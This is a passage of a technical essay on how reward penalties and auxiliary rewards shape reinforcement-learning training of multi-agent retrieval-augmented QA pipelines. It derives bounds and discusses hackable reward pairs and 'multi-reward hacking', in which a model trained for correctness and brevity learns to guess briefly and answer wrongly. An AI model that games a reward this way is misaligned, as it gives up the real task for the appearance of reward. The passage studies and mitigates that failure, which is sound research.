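| Component left out of joint training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.29 | 46.40 | 48.59 |
| Rewriter | 46.05 | 45.70 | 48.14 |
| Selector | 47.61 | 45.95 | 48.23 |
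| Generator | 46.91 | 45.62 | 47.77 |

A component left out of joint training receives neither the shared reward nor its own penalty, so the drop in F1 reflects the loss of both. The table would look much the same if the penalties did nothing, and could even look like this if they did slight harm that the shared reward outweighed. The selector has the largest penalty, but leaving it out of joint training lowered F1 the least, by 0.36 to 0.68 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to ignore irrelevant documents by itself.

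The only evidence about the speed of convergence comes from the same comparison. On AmbigQA, F1 rose fastest and highest when all three components took part in training, and most slowly without the generator. This supports training the components together, but it does not test the claim that penalties speed up convergence. That would require training the full pipeline with and without penalties, and the paper reports no such experiment in its main text or appendices.

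Chen and colleagues also do not report how often the components broke their rules. If the rewriter almost never wrote five sub-questions after its warm start, its penalty was almost always zero and had little chance to affect training. In their one worked example, it wrote one sub-question before joint training and two afterwards. But the penalties are large compared with the gains. The entire gain on HotpotQA is 0.036 on the scale of the reward, and a rewriter that broke its rule in 7% of runs would lose that much on average. The penalties are a reasonable precaution, but their effect is unknown.

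### MAO-ARAG puts a price on each workflow

A limit of four sub-questions does not prevent waste below it. In *MAO-ARAG*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran MMOA-RAG's sequence of steps on GPT-4o-mini, apparently without its joint training. The pipeline made four searches per question on six of seven test sets and nearly four on the seventh. Its model calls cost over six times as much as those of a simple pipeline that searches once and answers, and its average F1 was lower (39.28 compared with 43.94). Many of the questions needed only one fact, so four searches were excessive.

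MAO-ARAG replaces the fixed sequence with a planner, a language model that chooses a workflow for each question. The planner can have the question answered from memory, call for a search first, or add a rewriter or a document selector. It can also split the question into parts and plan each one in a later turn. Reinforcement learning trains only the planner, a Qwen2.5-7B model. The components that carry out its plans run on GPT-4o-mini.

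In each turn, the planner receives

R_planner = F1 − α (token cost + turn cost + search cost) − format penalty

The format penalty is 1 if the system cannot execute the workflow and 0 otherwise. Each of the three costs lies between 0 and 1, and the weight α sets their importance relative to F1. The search cost is 1 if the workflow includes a search. The token cost is proportional to the price of the model calls and equals 1 for the most expensive workflow, which costs about $0.0006.

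| Workflow | Token cost | Search cost | Deduction at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.26 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Search, then answer | 0.26 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Search, select documents, then answer | 0.61 | 1 | 0.16 |

The formula penalizes one search as much as $0.0006 of model calls. Chen and colleagues weighted all three costs equally in their study, though they note that a working system could convert them into money. They suggest that this rough weighting may be one reason their results fluctuated from one value of α to the next.

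The turn penalty applies when the planner splits a question, which leads to further turns. The system must answer dependent parts one after another, taking an extra turn for each, but it can answer independent parts together in one extra turn. Chen and colleagues explain the penalty this way, but their table of penalties reverses it, with a fixed 0.25 for dependent parts and up to 1 for independent ones. If training followed the table, the penalty discouraged the faster method.

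MAO-ARAG gives every turn in a run the same F1 score, then subtracts from each turn's reward the penalties for the planner's decisions in that turn. If the planner searches in the second turn, it loses reward for that turn but not for the first.

### What happened when the price went up

Chen and colleagues trained planners with several values of α and averaged their results on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, whose questions are mostly one-hop. As α rose, token costs, searches, turns and F1 generally fell. F1 fell rapidly above α = 0.2 because the planner tended to choose workflows that were too simple.

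Their other results help explain why. On these two test sets, GPT-4o-mini scored 7 to 8 points higher with a single search than from memory, a gain of less than 0.08 on the reward's scale. At α = 0.1, a search subtracts 0.1 from the reward, more than it adds on an average question. The planner can still benefit from searching on questions where the documents help more than usual. At α = 0.2, a search has to raise expected F1 by 0.2 to offset the penalty, which happens on fewer questions.

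The best scores in *MAO-ARAG* come from setting α = 0, which removes the cost penalty. On average over seven test sets, training with this setting raised F1 from 44.38 to 52.91, the number of searches per question from 1.7 to 2.3, and the cost of model calls by about 70%. The strongest rival, Search-o1, reached an F1 of 49.83 with 3.5 searches per question. The penalty lets the designer accept worse answers in return for lower costs.

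Even without a cost penalty in training, the planner settled on exactly one turn and one search per question on all three one-hop test sets. For simple questions, rewarding F1 alone was apparently enough to keep the workflow short.

The format penalty stayed in place at every value of α, so these experiments do not show what it contributed. Chen and colleagues could not train planners with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters directly, which they attributed to the small models' difficulty in following instructions. This suggests that the penalty helps little when a model rarely produces a valid workflow, because the model then receives the penalty nearly every time and has few good examples to reinforce. After supervised training on the large planner's outputs, both small models came within about half a point of its F1. Reinforcement learning then added less than 0.3 points.

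MAO-ARAG also moved MMOA-RAG's limit on sub-questions from the reward to the instructions, which tell the component that splits dependent questions to write at most four. JADE's prompts set the same limit.

### JADE separates shared from individual charges

MAO-ARAG trains one component, so there is only one place to put a penalty. JADE uses a similar planner but also trains the components that carry out its plans, all on one Qwen2.5-7B model. The designer then has to decide which of them should lose reward when a run is expensive or an output is malformed. *JADE* treats these cases differently. At the end of a run, all components share the reward

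R_global = F1 − α (rounds / 3) − β (searches / 3)

where β is now the weight on searches and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. A component that breaks its output format also receives −1 at the step where it does so.

Suppose a run takes three rounds and two searches and ends with a correct answer. With both weights at 0.1, the deductions are 0.1 for the rounds and 0.067 for the searches, so the shared reward is 0.83. If the document selector wrote a malformed list, it also receives an additional reward of −1 at that step. MMOA-RAG, by contrast, does not share penalties, so a rewriter that writes five sub-questions does not change the rewards of the selector and the generator.

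It may seem unfair to charge the component that writes the final answer for searches it did not choose. But by then the number of searches is fixed, whatever the answer says. If C is the search cost, y the answer and π the policy that writes it, then

E[C ∇ log π(y)] = 0

The shared penalty adds noise but does not, on average, push the answer in any direction. A critic whose input shows how many searches have taken place can remove much of that noise. The planner's output affects C, so the same penalty does push the planner towards fewer searches.

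This makes a shared penalty suitable for problems that several components cause together. In JADE, the number of searches depends on both the planner and how another component splits the question. With a shared penalty, the designer does not have to work out how much each contributed, and all components keep the same objective. An individual penalty suits a fault that a program can trace to a single output, such as a malformed list. It gives the component that produced the output a clear signal even when the final answer is correct, but the components no longer have identical objectives. If a badly worded sub-question makes the selector more likely to break its format, only the selector loses reward.

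*JADE* describes the format penalty as "non-transferable", but its training procedure joins all the steps of a run into one sequence before it computes the advantages, so a later penalty can affect earlier steps. *JADE* does not state its discount factor, but with MMOA-RAG's value of 0.95, applied once per step, an unexpected penalty of −1 on the selector would lower the advantage of a planner two steps earlier by about 0.9. That is useful if the plan led to the selector's mistake. Otherwise it is noise, which should average out over many runs but slows learning. MMOA-RAG avoids this problem by keeping a separate record for each component.

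### Tests of JADE's cost penalty

*JADE* tests the cost penalty by varying its weights. Raising α alone reduced the number of rounds, and raising β alone reduced the number of searches. F1 fell moderately at the higher weights, such as α = 0.5. With both weights at 0.1, the system behaved normally until around training step 100, when its runs suddenly became much shorter. It ended up answering every question after a single search, as it also did with both weights at 0.2, and its answers became markedly worse.

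According to *JADE*, the combined penalty was too high for complex workflows to remain worthwhile. But the size of the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. With both weights at 0.1, going from one round and one search to three of each adds 0.13 to the penalty. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, it adds 0.33, yet the damage there was only moderate. Chance may have played a part, since a planner that happens to stop splitting questions early in training no longer gets the experience it needs to learn that splitting helps. Repeating each setting several times would help to separate these possibilities.

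On the same Qwen model and seven test sets, JADE reached an average F1 of 53.86, compared with 45.57 for MMOA-RAG. Most of the advantage was on multi-hop questions, where JADE can search again after getting the first results. The two systems differ in much more than their penalties, so this gap is only weak evidence about which way of applying penalties is better.

A more controlled comparison tests JADE with and without its document selector. Before training, adding the selector lowered the average F1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA from 41.74 to 41.13. After joint training, JADE scored 58.24 with the selector and 57.10 without it. The selector thus became useful during training, but its format penalty applied throughout, and *JADE* reports no run without that penalty. *MMOA-RAG* and *MAO-ARAG* also report no runs without their format penalties, so in all three systems only the cost penalties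 have been tested directly.

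## How a penalty changes which behaviour is best

The experiments with MMOA-RAG and its successors do not establish what most of their penalties do. The reward formulas can still show which behaviour earns the most reward with a penalty, and how much F1 it loses.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

The 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers extra rewards that an agent receives at every step of a task. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

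F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay. This is the potential-based shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The guarantee holds because the added terms cancel. In a run of three steps with γ = 1, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

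The term for each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so the total does not depend on the route.

In the classic case of shaping without this property, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent in a bicycle simulation for riding towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward on each lap. If the agent earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing when it rides away, a loop that goes ten metres forward and ten metres back earns ten points a lap. If the potential is instead minus the distance to the goal, again with γ = 1, the agent also loses a point for each metre it moves away, so the lap earns nothing.

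The end of a run needs separate treatment. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the total for a run of N steps:

total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state s₀ is the same whatever the agent does, so its potential cannot affect the choice between policies, but the final state s_N depends on the agent's actions. In one of Grześ's examples, an agent can finish in a state worth 100 with a potential of 10, or in a state worth nothing with a potential of 1,000. With γ = 1, the worthless state brings 1,000 and the good one 110, so the optimal policy changes even though the extra reward is potential-based. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops fixes this, because every run from the same start then gains the same amount, −Φ(s₀). Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that this kind of shaping preserves the ranking of all policies by their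 returns as well as the optimal policy.

### Penalties on finished text

Yang and colleagues explain that a language model's state is the prompt plus the text so far, and that the discount factor is usually 1. A finished output is therefore a final state with a potential of zero, so potential-based shaping adds the same total to the reward for every output to a given prompt. MMOA-RAG's sub-question penalty adds 0 for an output with four sub-questions and −0.5 for one with five. These totals differ for the same prompt, so no potential can produce them.

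A designer could assign a potential of −0.5 to every finished output that breaks the rule. That would reproduce the penalty exactly, but Grześ ruled out non-zero final potentials. A legitimate version would drop the potential to −0.5 when the fifth sub-question begins and return it to zero at the end, so the rewriter would lose half a point mid-output and regain it with the last token. An output with five sub-questions would then earn the same total reward as before, and GRPO, if it scores each output by its total reward, would make the same updates. A term that is guaranteed not to change which behaviour is best cannot deter anything that F1 rewards, so a designer who wants a deterrent has to give up that guarantee.

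How much can that cost? The answer below, like the results on break-even gains, bonuses and games that follow it, is a derivation from the reward formulas and not a published result. Let J(π) be the expected F1 of a component's policy π with the other components held fixed, q(π) the probability that it breaks the rule, and c the deduction. If π* has the highest expected F1 and π̂ the highest penalised reward, then

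J(π̂) − c·q(π̂) ≥ J(π*) − c·q(π*)

and therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c·[q(π*) − q(π̂)] ≤ c·q(π*)

The penalty lowers F1 by at most the deduction times the rate at which the policy that is best without the penalty breaks the rule. If that policy never breaks the rule, the loss is zero and it remains optimal under a penalty of any size. If it breaks the rule on 10% of questions, a deduction of 0.5 can lower F1 by up to 0.05, which is more than MMOA-RAG's entire gain from joint training on HotpotQA.

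A best policy that breaks the rule can also remain best under the penalty, but only if the gain from breaking the rule is larger than the deduction. Penalties sacrifice the least task performance when policies tie. For example, if a duplicate in the selector's list leaves F1 unchanged, the deduction makes the clean list the better choice without lowering F1.

### The break-even gain

The break-even gain is the improvement in task reward that makes a penalised action worth taking. If an action raises the probability of breaking the rule by Δq, its expected cost is c·Δq, so it pays only if

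increase in expected F1 > c·Δq

A fifth sub-question raises the rewriter's probability of a violation from 0 to 1, so Δq is 1 and the break-even gain is the full deduction of 0.5. A sixth has a break-even gain of zero, because the fifth has already triggered the deduction. For the selector, the break-even gain is 1, the full range of F1.

Suppose that for some questions the pipeline answers correctly 40% of the time with four sub-questions and 80% of the time with five, and otherwise scores zero. The fifth sub-question doubles the expected F1 from 0.4 to 0.8, but the 0.5 penalty reduces the rewriter's expected reward to 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 it gets with four.

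The penalty reverses the direction of training. If the rewriter currently writes four and five sub-questions equally often, its average penalised reward is 0.35. Five sub-questions then have an average advantage of −0.05 and four have +0.05, so training moves the rewriter towards four. Without the penalty, the average reward would be 0.6, and the advantages would be +0.2 for five and −0.2 for four. Training would then move the rewriter towards five, which doubles the score.

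The rewriter might do better to write five sub-questions only for the questions that need them, but it can learn this only if something in the wording distinguishes those questions. Otherwise, what matters is the average gain over the whole group, which here is below 0.5 even though the extra sub-question completely fixes some answers.

The KL penalty keeps the rule penalty from eliminating outputs with five sub-questions. For a reward with a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β = 0.1 and we treat all outputs with the same number of sub-questions alike, the odds of five sub-questions against four fall to exp(−0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.37 times their value in the supervised model. Without the rule penalty, they would rise to about 55 times that value. At the break-even gain, training leaves the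 odds unchanged.

Because the deduction is flat, it can also encourage larger violations. Suppose six sub-questions would raise the expected F1 in this example to 0.95.

| Sub-questions | Expected F1 | Deduction | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Five | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Six | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Six is now the best choice for the rewriter, although its designer wanted at most four. Training may not find it, because a rewriter that usually writes four and occasionally tries five will learn that five is worse, and may stop trying higher numbers before it has tried six often enough to learn that six is better.

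### A penalty is also a bonus

A flat deduction for breaking a rule and a flat bonus for keeping it differ by a constant:

−c·[rule broken] = c·[rule kept] − c

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The constant does not affect the direction of training, because adding c to every reward also raises the baseline by c and leaves the advantages unchanged.

For example, four rewriter outputs might have F1 scores of 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, with only the first breaking the limit of four. The table gives their GRPO advantages under a deduction of 0.5 and under a bonus of 0.5.

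| Output | F1 | Reward with deduction | Reward with bonus | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sub-questions | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Two sub-questions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Three sub-questions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| One sub-question | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.69 |

The group mean is 0.325 with the deduction and 0.825 with the bonus, but the standard deviation is the same. PPO also reaches the same result with either, although its critic first has to learn a different average reward.

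A penalty also affects the outputs that follow the rule. When some outputs in a group break it, training makes the others more probable than they would have been without the penalty. If every answer in the group is wrong, the update depends only on which outputs followed the rule.

A penalty for bad steps and a bonus for good ones are equivalent only if they differ by a constant. JADE deducts 1 at each step where a component breaks its format. A bonus of 1 for each well-formed step would differ from this deduction by the number of steps, which the planner can influence. The planner could then raise its reward by adding well-formed steps that accomplish nothing, much as the bicycle agent added laps. Discounting causes a smaller problem of the same kind. With γ below 1, a bonus at the end of a short output is worth more than the same bonus at the end of a long one, so it favours brevity. For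 runs of variable length, a deduction is therefore safer if the designer does not want to reward length, although deductions at every step can encourage finishing early.

### Components with separate penalties

Chen and colleagues describe MMOA-RAG as fully cooperative, but its separate penalties turn the pipeline into a game between its components. Training in such a game tends to settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no component can raise its own expected reward by changing its policy alone.

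Suppose that each expected penalty depends only on the policy of the component that pays it. Writing J for the expected shared reward and Cᵢ for component i's expected penalty, which is zero or negative, component i receives on average

Uᵢ = J(π₁, …, πₙ) + Cᵢ(πᵢ)

Now define one function for the whole pipeline, the shared reward plus all the penalties:

W = J(π₁, …, πₙ) + C₁(π₁) + … + Cₙ(πₙ)

If component i alone changes its policy, every other penalty stays as it was. Uᵢ and W then change by exactly the same amount:

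ΔUᵢ = ΔJ + ΔCᵢ = ΔW

Game theorists call a game with such a function a potential game. The potential here depends on all the policies, whereas the potential in reward shaping depends on the state.

Whenever one component raises its own reward while the others' policies stay fixed, W also rises, so a sequence of such improvements can never return to where it began. The combination of policies with the highest W is a Nash equilibrium. The components therefore behave as if W were their shared reward, even though each one's reward includes only its own penalty. Subtracting every penalty from every component's reward would leave the equilibria the same and add noise.

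The components can still settle at an equilibrium well below the maximum of W. This can happen when a new kind of sub-question helps only if the selector also changes, because neither component then gains by changing alone.

### When one component causes another's penalty

In MMOA-RAG, the condition for this result clearly holds only for the rewriter, whose only input is its prompt and the user's question. The generator also reads the documents that the selector chose. If those documents lead it to write too much, the penalty lowers the generator's reward but not the selector's.

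The consequences can be worse than slight unfairness. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the selector can give the generator a short or long list of documents, and the generator can write in a brief or full style. Full answers based on long lists exceed the length limit 60% of the time, which lowers the generator's reward by 0.3 on average. Neither component breaks any other rule.

| Document list | Style of answer | Expected F1 (the selector's reward) | Generator's reward |
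|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Full | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Long | Full | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Long | Brief | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Short | Brief | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Starting from short lists and full answers, the selector gains 0.10 by switching to long lists. This lowers the generator's reward by 0.20, and the generator recovers half of that by switching to brief answers. Short lists give the selector a higher reward when answers are brief, so it switches back. The generator then gains 0.05 by returning to full answers, and the cycle starts again. No function like W can exist here, because each move raises the reward of the component that makes it, so the function would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value.

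The only equilibrium in this example is a mixture in which the selector uses long lists a third of the time and the generator writes full answers a third of the time. Expected F1 is then about 0.52. If the penalty for overlong answers also applied to the selector, the selector's reward would be only 0.35 when it used long lists and the generator wrote full answers. Short lists with full answers would then be stable, with an F1 of 0.55 and no violations.

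Influence from upstream does not always produce a cycle. If long lists added the same risk of an overrun to both styles of answer, the generator's choice between styles would not depend on that risk, and a potential would exist. But that potential would leave out the part of the penalty that the selector causes, so the selector would still have no incentive to reduce it. Of the three penalties in MMOA-RAG, the generator's length limit is therefore the best candidate for sharing, as JADE does with its penalties for rounds and searches, although sharing it makes the selector's reward noisier.

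### What shared weights change

So far the components have been separate players, but those in MMOA-RAG share one set of weights, θ, so none can change its policy while the weights stay fixed for the others. Before clipping, and apart from the KL term, the combined update points on average in the direction

E[(R_shared + P_R) ∇ log π_R] + E[(R_shared + P_S) ∇ log π_S] + E[(R_shared + P_G) ∇ log π_G]

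where R, S and G stand for the rewriter, selector and generator, and each gradient is with respect to θ. If every penalty depends only on its own component's policy, this sum is exactly the gradient of W. Training then climbs W directly, as a single learner would, although it can still stop at a local maximum.

If the selector influences the generator's penalty, the full gradient of W has another term, E[P_G ∇ log π_S], and the rewriter may contribute a similar one. MMOA-RAG omits these terms because P_G enters only the generator's record, and sharing weights does not restore them. The KL penalty leaves out the selector's effect in the same way. The selector's choice of documents also affects how far the generator drifts from the supervised model, but only the generator's reward reflects that drift.

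Shared weights have another effect that the formulas for separate players leave out. A penalty that shortens the generator's answers changes parameters that the rewriter also uses, so it may shorten the rewriter's sub-questions too. The different prompts limit this spillover, but nothing in the reward prevents it. It can help or harm. For example, if the model tends to repeat itself in every role, the selector's penalty for duplicates might also reduce duplicate sub-questions.

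### Potential-based shaping with several agents

Potential-based shaping avoids these conflicts because it leaves every agent's incentives unchanged. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that it does not change a game's Nash equilibria, however many of the agents receive it. Their proof applies the cancellation to one agent at a time. When the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts the return of each of that agent's policies by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so its best responses stay the same. Grześ reports that Lu and colleagues independently proved the same result, allowed each agent its own potential, and showed that shaping must be potential-based for the result to hold in general.

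The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game in which two agents each choose between actions a and b. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe reward of 9 or to a second round. In the second round, the agents receive 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe reward is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Failing to match is not, because the first agent could have taken the safe reward instead.

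Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of simple learning agents on the game 100 times, with several kinds of extra reward.

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Agents matched 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | Agents matched 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours mismatching | Agents never matched and took the safe reward |
| Bonuses for reaching certain states, not potential-based | Agents settled on mismatching |

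The misleading potential led the agents to a worse equilibrium but could not make them settle on mismatching. The plain bonuses could, because they included 30 points for reaching the mismatch state, which raised its reward from −10 to +20, more than the reward for a match. Like these bonuses, a rule penalty in a pipeline can create equilibria that the shared reward alone would not have.

The guarantee again depends on how the episode ends. Grześ ended the same game as soon as the agents reached the outcome state of the second round and gave the mismatch state a large potential, which made mismatching an equilibrium. In Devlin and Kudenko's version, the agents took one more step before the episode ended, which cancelled the potential of the outcome state.

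Whether this result is useful in a pipeline depends on the training method. Shaping helped in the game because the agents learned from each step and so explored differently. If a component writes one output and learns only from its total reward, shaping would add the same constant to the reward for every output. Potential-based terms can therefore help only where a component acts over several steps and the algorithm evaluates those steps separately.

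### Hackable reward pairs

Skalse and colleagues provide a way to describe the conflict between F1 and its penalised version. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Here the two rewards are F1 and the rewriter's penalised reward. In the example with four and five sub-questions, going from five to four lowers F1 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the penalised reward from 0.3 to 0.4, so the pair is hackable. In general, the two rewards rank two policies in opposite orders whenever one policy has a higher expected F1 than the other, but by less than the break-even gain.

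A smaller deduction does not make the pair unhackable if the set includes all random policies. Under the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, the pair would be unhackable on that set only if one reward were constant or both ranked all policies identically. The rankings differ if two policies have the same F1 but break the rule at different rates. If the deduction is only 0.02, a rewriter that writes five sub-questions 51% of the time, and otherwise writes one useless sub-question that leads to a score of zero, has an expected F1 of 0.408. That is higher than the 0.4 from always writing four, but its penalised reward is 0.398, so the order reverses.

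The reversal is real but tiny because, by the bound derived earlier, a policy with a higher penalised reward can fall short on F1 by at most the deduction. Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser standard that ignores reversals smaller than some tolerance ε. A penalty of c always meets that standard, relative to F1, if ε is at least c. This guarantee is reassuring for a deduction of 0.02, much less so for 0.5, and meaningless for the selector's deduction of 1.

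Restricting the policies to a finite set, such as those that never choose at random, can help. Skalse and colleagues proved that any reward then has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result also requires that the policies not all lie on a single line when one plots how often each takes each action in each state. Two policies always lie on a line, so the result does not cover them. In the sub-question example, if four and five are the only options, a deduction below 0.4 leaves their order unchanged, one above 0.4 reverses it, and one of exactly 0.4 makes the penalised reward the same for both.

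With more options, a small deduction can work purely as a tie-breaker. If the possible outputs for one question have expected F1 scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, a deduction of 0.05 never reverses a difference in F1 and only separates outputs that score the same. This does not hold for the average over many questions, where nine needless violations on other questions can outweigh a gain of 0.4 on one. It also does not extend to training, which samples outputs at random.

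The definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it does not establish which one better matches what the designer wants. Suppose the designer thinks an extra sub-question justifies the added search only if it raises F1 by more than 0.02. F1 alone then wrongly favours a fifth sub-question that adds between 0 and 0.02, while the reward with the 0.5 deduction wrongly discourages one that adds between 0.02 and 0.5. The penalty is an improvement if most fifth sub-questions add almost nothing, and a mistake if many of them add 0.1. Before training, the designer can estimate how these gains are distributed by running the pipeline on the same questions with four and with five sub-questions.

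A hackable pair of rewards does no harm if training never reaches the policies on which they disagree, and training has no particular reason to produce the mixture with 51%. The original example is more worrying because the policy with half the F1 earns the highest penalised reward, so better training brings the rewriter closer to that policy.

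## What happens when the auxiliary term is easier to earn than the task reward

When a model can earn an auxiliary reward more easily than the task reward, training on their sum can teach it to collect the easy reward and abandon the task. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. One problem asks for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ after division by 21. A model trained on correctness alone worked through it in 205 tokens and gave the right answer, 4, while a model trained on both rewards wrote eight tokens and incorrectly answered 1.

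Neither reward was faulty by itself, since brevity is a reasonable goal. Li and colleagues use the term multi-reward hacking for cases where the policy that maximises the combined reward does worse on the designer's true objective than some other policy would. The combined reward and the true objective are then a hackable pair, as Skalse and colleagues define it, and they conflict at the policy that training aims for.

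### Guessing and working it out

To explain the failure, Li and colleagues analyse a model that can respond to a question by guessing briefly, working the problem out, or writing something that earns nothing. Each reward is either 0 or 1.

| Approach | Correct and brief | Correct only | Brief only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Work it out | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

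The parameter η is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that working the problem out still gives a correct answer when the response does not earn both.

A rule for combining two rewards is symmetric if swapping them leaves the result unchanged, as with a plain sum. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates drive the probability of guessing to 1 under any symmetric rule that gives a higher value when one reward is earned than when neither is, and at least as high a value when both are. The proof requires only that η and ρ are below 1, and it covers every starting policy, including one that nearly always works the problem out.

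A guess always earns the point for brevity, while a long attempt that goes wrong earns nothing. A symmetric rule values the brevity and correctness points equally, so it favors the more reliable one. If the two points are simply added, the expected reward for guessing exceeds the reward for working out the answer by (1 − η)(1 − ρ). With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing earns 1.10 on average and working it out earns 1.01, although guesses are correct 10% of the time and worked answers 91%.

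The result does not depend on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It also holds for exact policy gradient and for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean from each reward but does not divide.

The true objective can improve early in training and then get worse. Li and colleagues followed the calculated updates for these values of η and ρ, with a true objective that weights correctness 0.9 and brevity 0.1. The objective rose at first, while responses that earn nothing were disappearing, and then fell towards 0.19. A policy that always worked the problem out would have scored 0.83.

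The theorem describes average updates on a single question over unlimited time. In one of the calculated cases, guessing became dominant only after about a million updates, so a real training run could end long before that.

### How group normalisation erases a small weight

A designer who cares more about correctness than brevity might weight them 0.9 and 0.1, but GRPO can cancel that weighting. Suppose it samples four answers to each of two questions. For the easier question, one answer is long and correct, and another is brief and wrong. For the harder question, all four answers are wrong, and one of them is brief.

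| Question | Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Long, correct | 0.9 | 1.72 | 0.65 |
| Easier | Brief, wrong | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Easier | Long, wrong (two answers) | 0 | −0.66 | −0.25 |
| Harder | Brief, wrong | 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.075 |
| Harder | Long, wrong (three answers) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.025 |

GRPO reinforces the brief wrong answer to the harder question as strongly as it reinforces the correct answer to the easier one. Lowering the brevity weight to 0.001 would not change this, because the difference in reward between brief and long answers and the standard deviation that divides it would both shrink a hundredfold. If K of n wrong answers are brief, each brief answer has an advantage of √((n − K)/K) whatever the weight.

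Li and colleagues calculated which weights are safe for groups of eight when no answer can be both correct and brief. If working the problem out succeeds at least 75% of the time, any brevity weight below the correctness weight is safe. At a success rate of 50%, the brevity weight must stay below 52% or 29% of the correctness weight, depending on the starting policy. At 20%, guessing took over even when the brevity weight was a thousand times smaller and the starting policy worked the problem out 85% of the time. Training sets usually contain some questions this hard, so a single weight may not be safe for every question.

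Without the division, working out the answer earns more reward on average whenever its success rate exceeds the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the task weight. With a task weight of 0.9 and an auxiliary weight of 0.1, that threshold is about 11%.

An auxiliary term's weight can also stop limiting its influence when all the answers earn the same main reward. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers and adds a small auxiliary term. If all the answers agree, only the auxiliary term still varies, and its coefficient approximately cancels. The model then receives full-sized updates from a term meant to be minor, even if the shared answer is wrong.

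Dividing by a small standard deviation also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's update for a question has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

### Gating the auxiliary reward

Gating gives credit for the auxiliary behaviour only when the main task has succeeded. Li and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating. With a primary reward R_P and an auxiliary reward R_A, the model receives

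R = R_P (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the auxiliary bonus. With λ = 1, their usual setting, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a brief correct answer 1. On the harder question above, all four answers would earn 0 and the group would produce no update.

In the same three-approach model, Li and colleagues prove that GRPO with this reward leads to working the problem out from any starting point, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. They assume, however, that guessing and working it out are equally likely to earn both rewards. If long solutions are correct 80% of the time and short ones 45%, gating with λ = 1 gives an average reward of 0.40 for long solutions and 0.45 for short ones, so it favours the short solutions even though they are correct little more than half as often.

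The possible loss does have a limit, which follows from the formula, though it is not a published result. Let J_P be expected correctness, π* the policy with the highest J_P and π̂ the policy with the highest gated reward. Then

(1 + λ) J_P(π̂) ≥ E_π̂[R_P(1 + λR_A)] ≥ E_π*[R_P(1 + λR_A)] ≥ J_P(π*)

so π̂ keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of the best possible accuracy. That is half for λ = 1 and 80% for λ = 0.25. An ungated bonus offers no such proportional protection, because a policy that is never correct can still collect it.

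Gating requires designers to decide which reward comes first, the anchor, and Li and colleagues propose a test for those who are unsure. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and choose the reward that moved it least. They expect a reward with a shortcut to move the model further, because it pulls the model towards text it would almost never have written before. They measure the distance as KL divergence per token on text from the trained copy, because the original model's text would rarely contain the new shortcut. In all eight Qwen settings, the auxiliary reward moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, which made correctness the anchor.

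The test could fail if the auxiliary behaviour is already common. Training on list format alone would hardly change a model that nearly always writes a valid list of documents, so a designer relying on the test might choose format as the anchor. In a question-answering pipeline, the designer already knows that the answer matters most and doesn't need the test.

### Brief answers and negative answers

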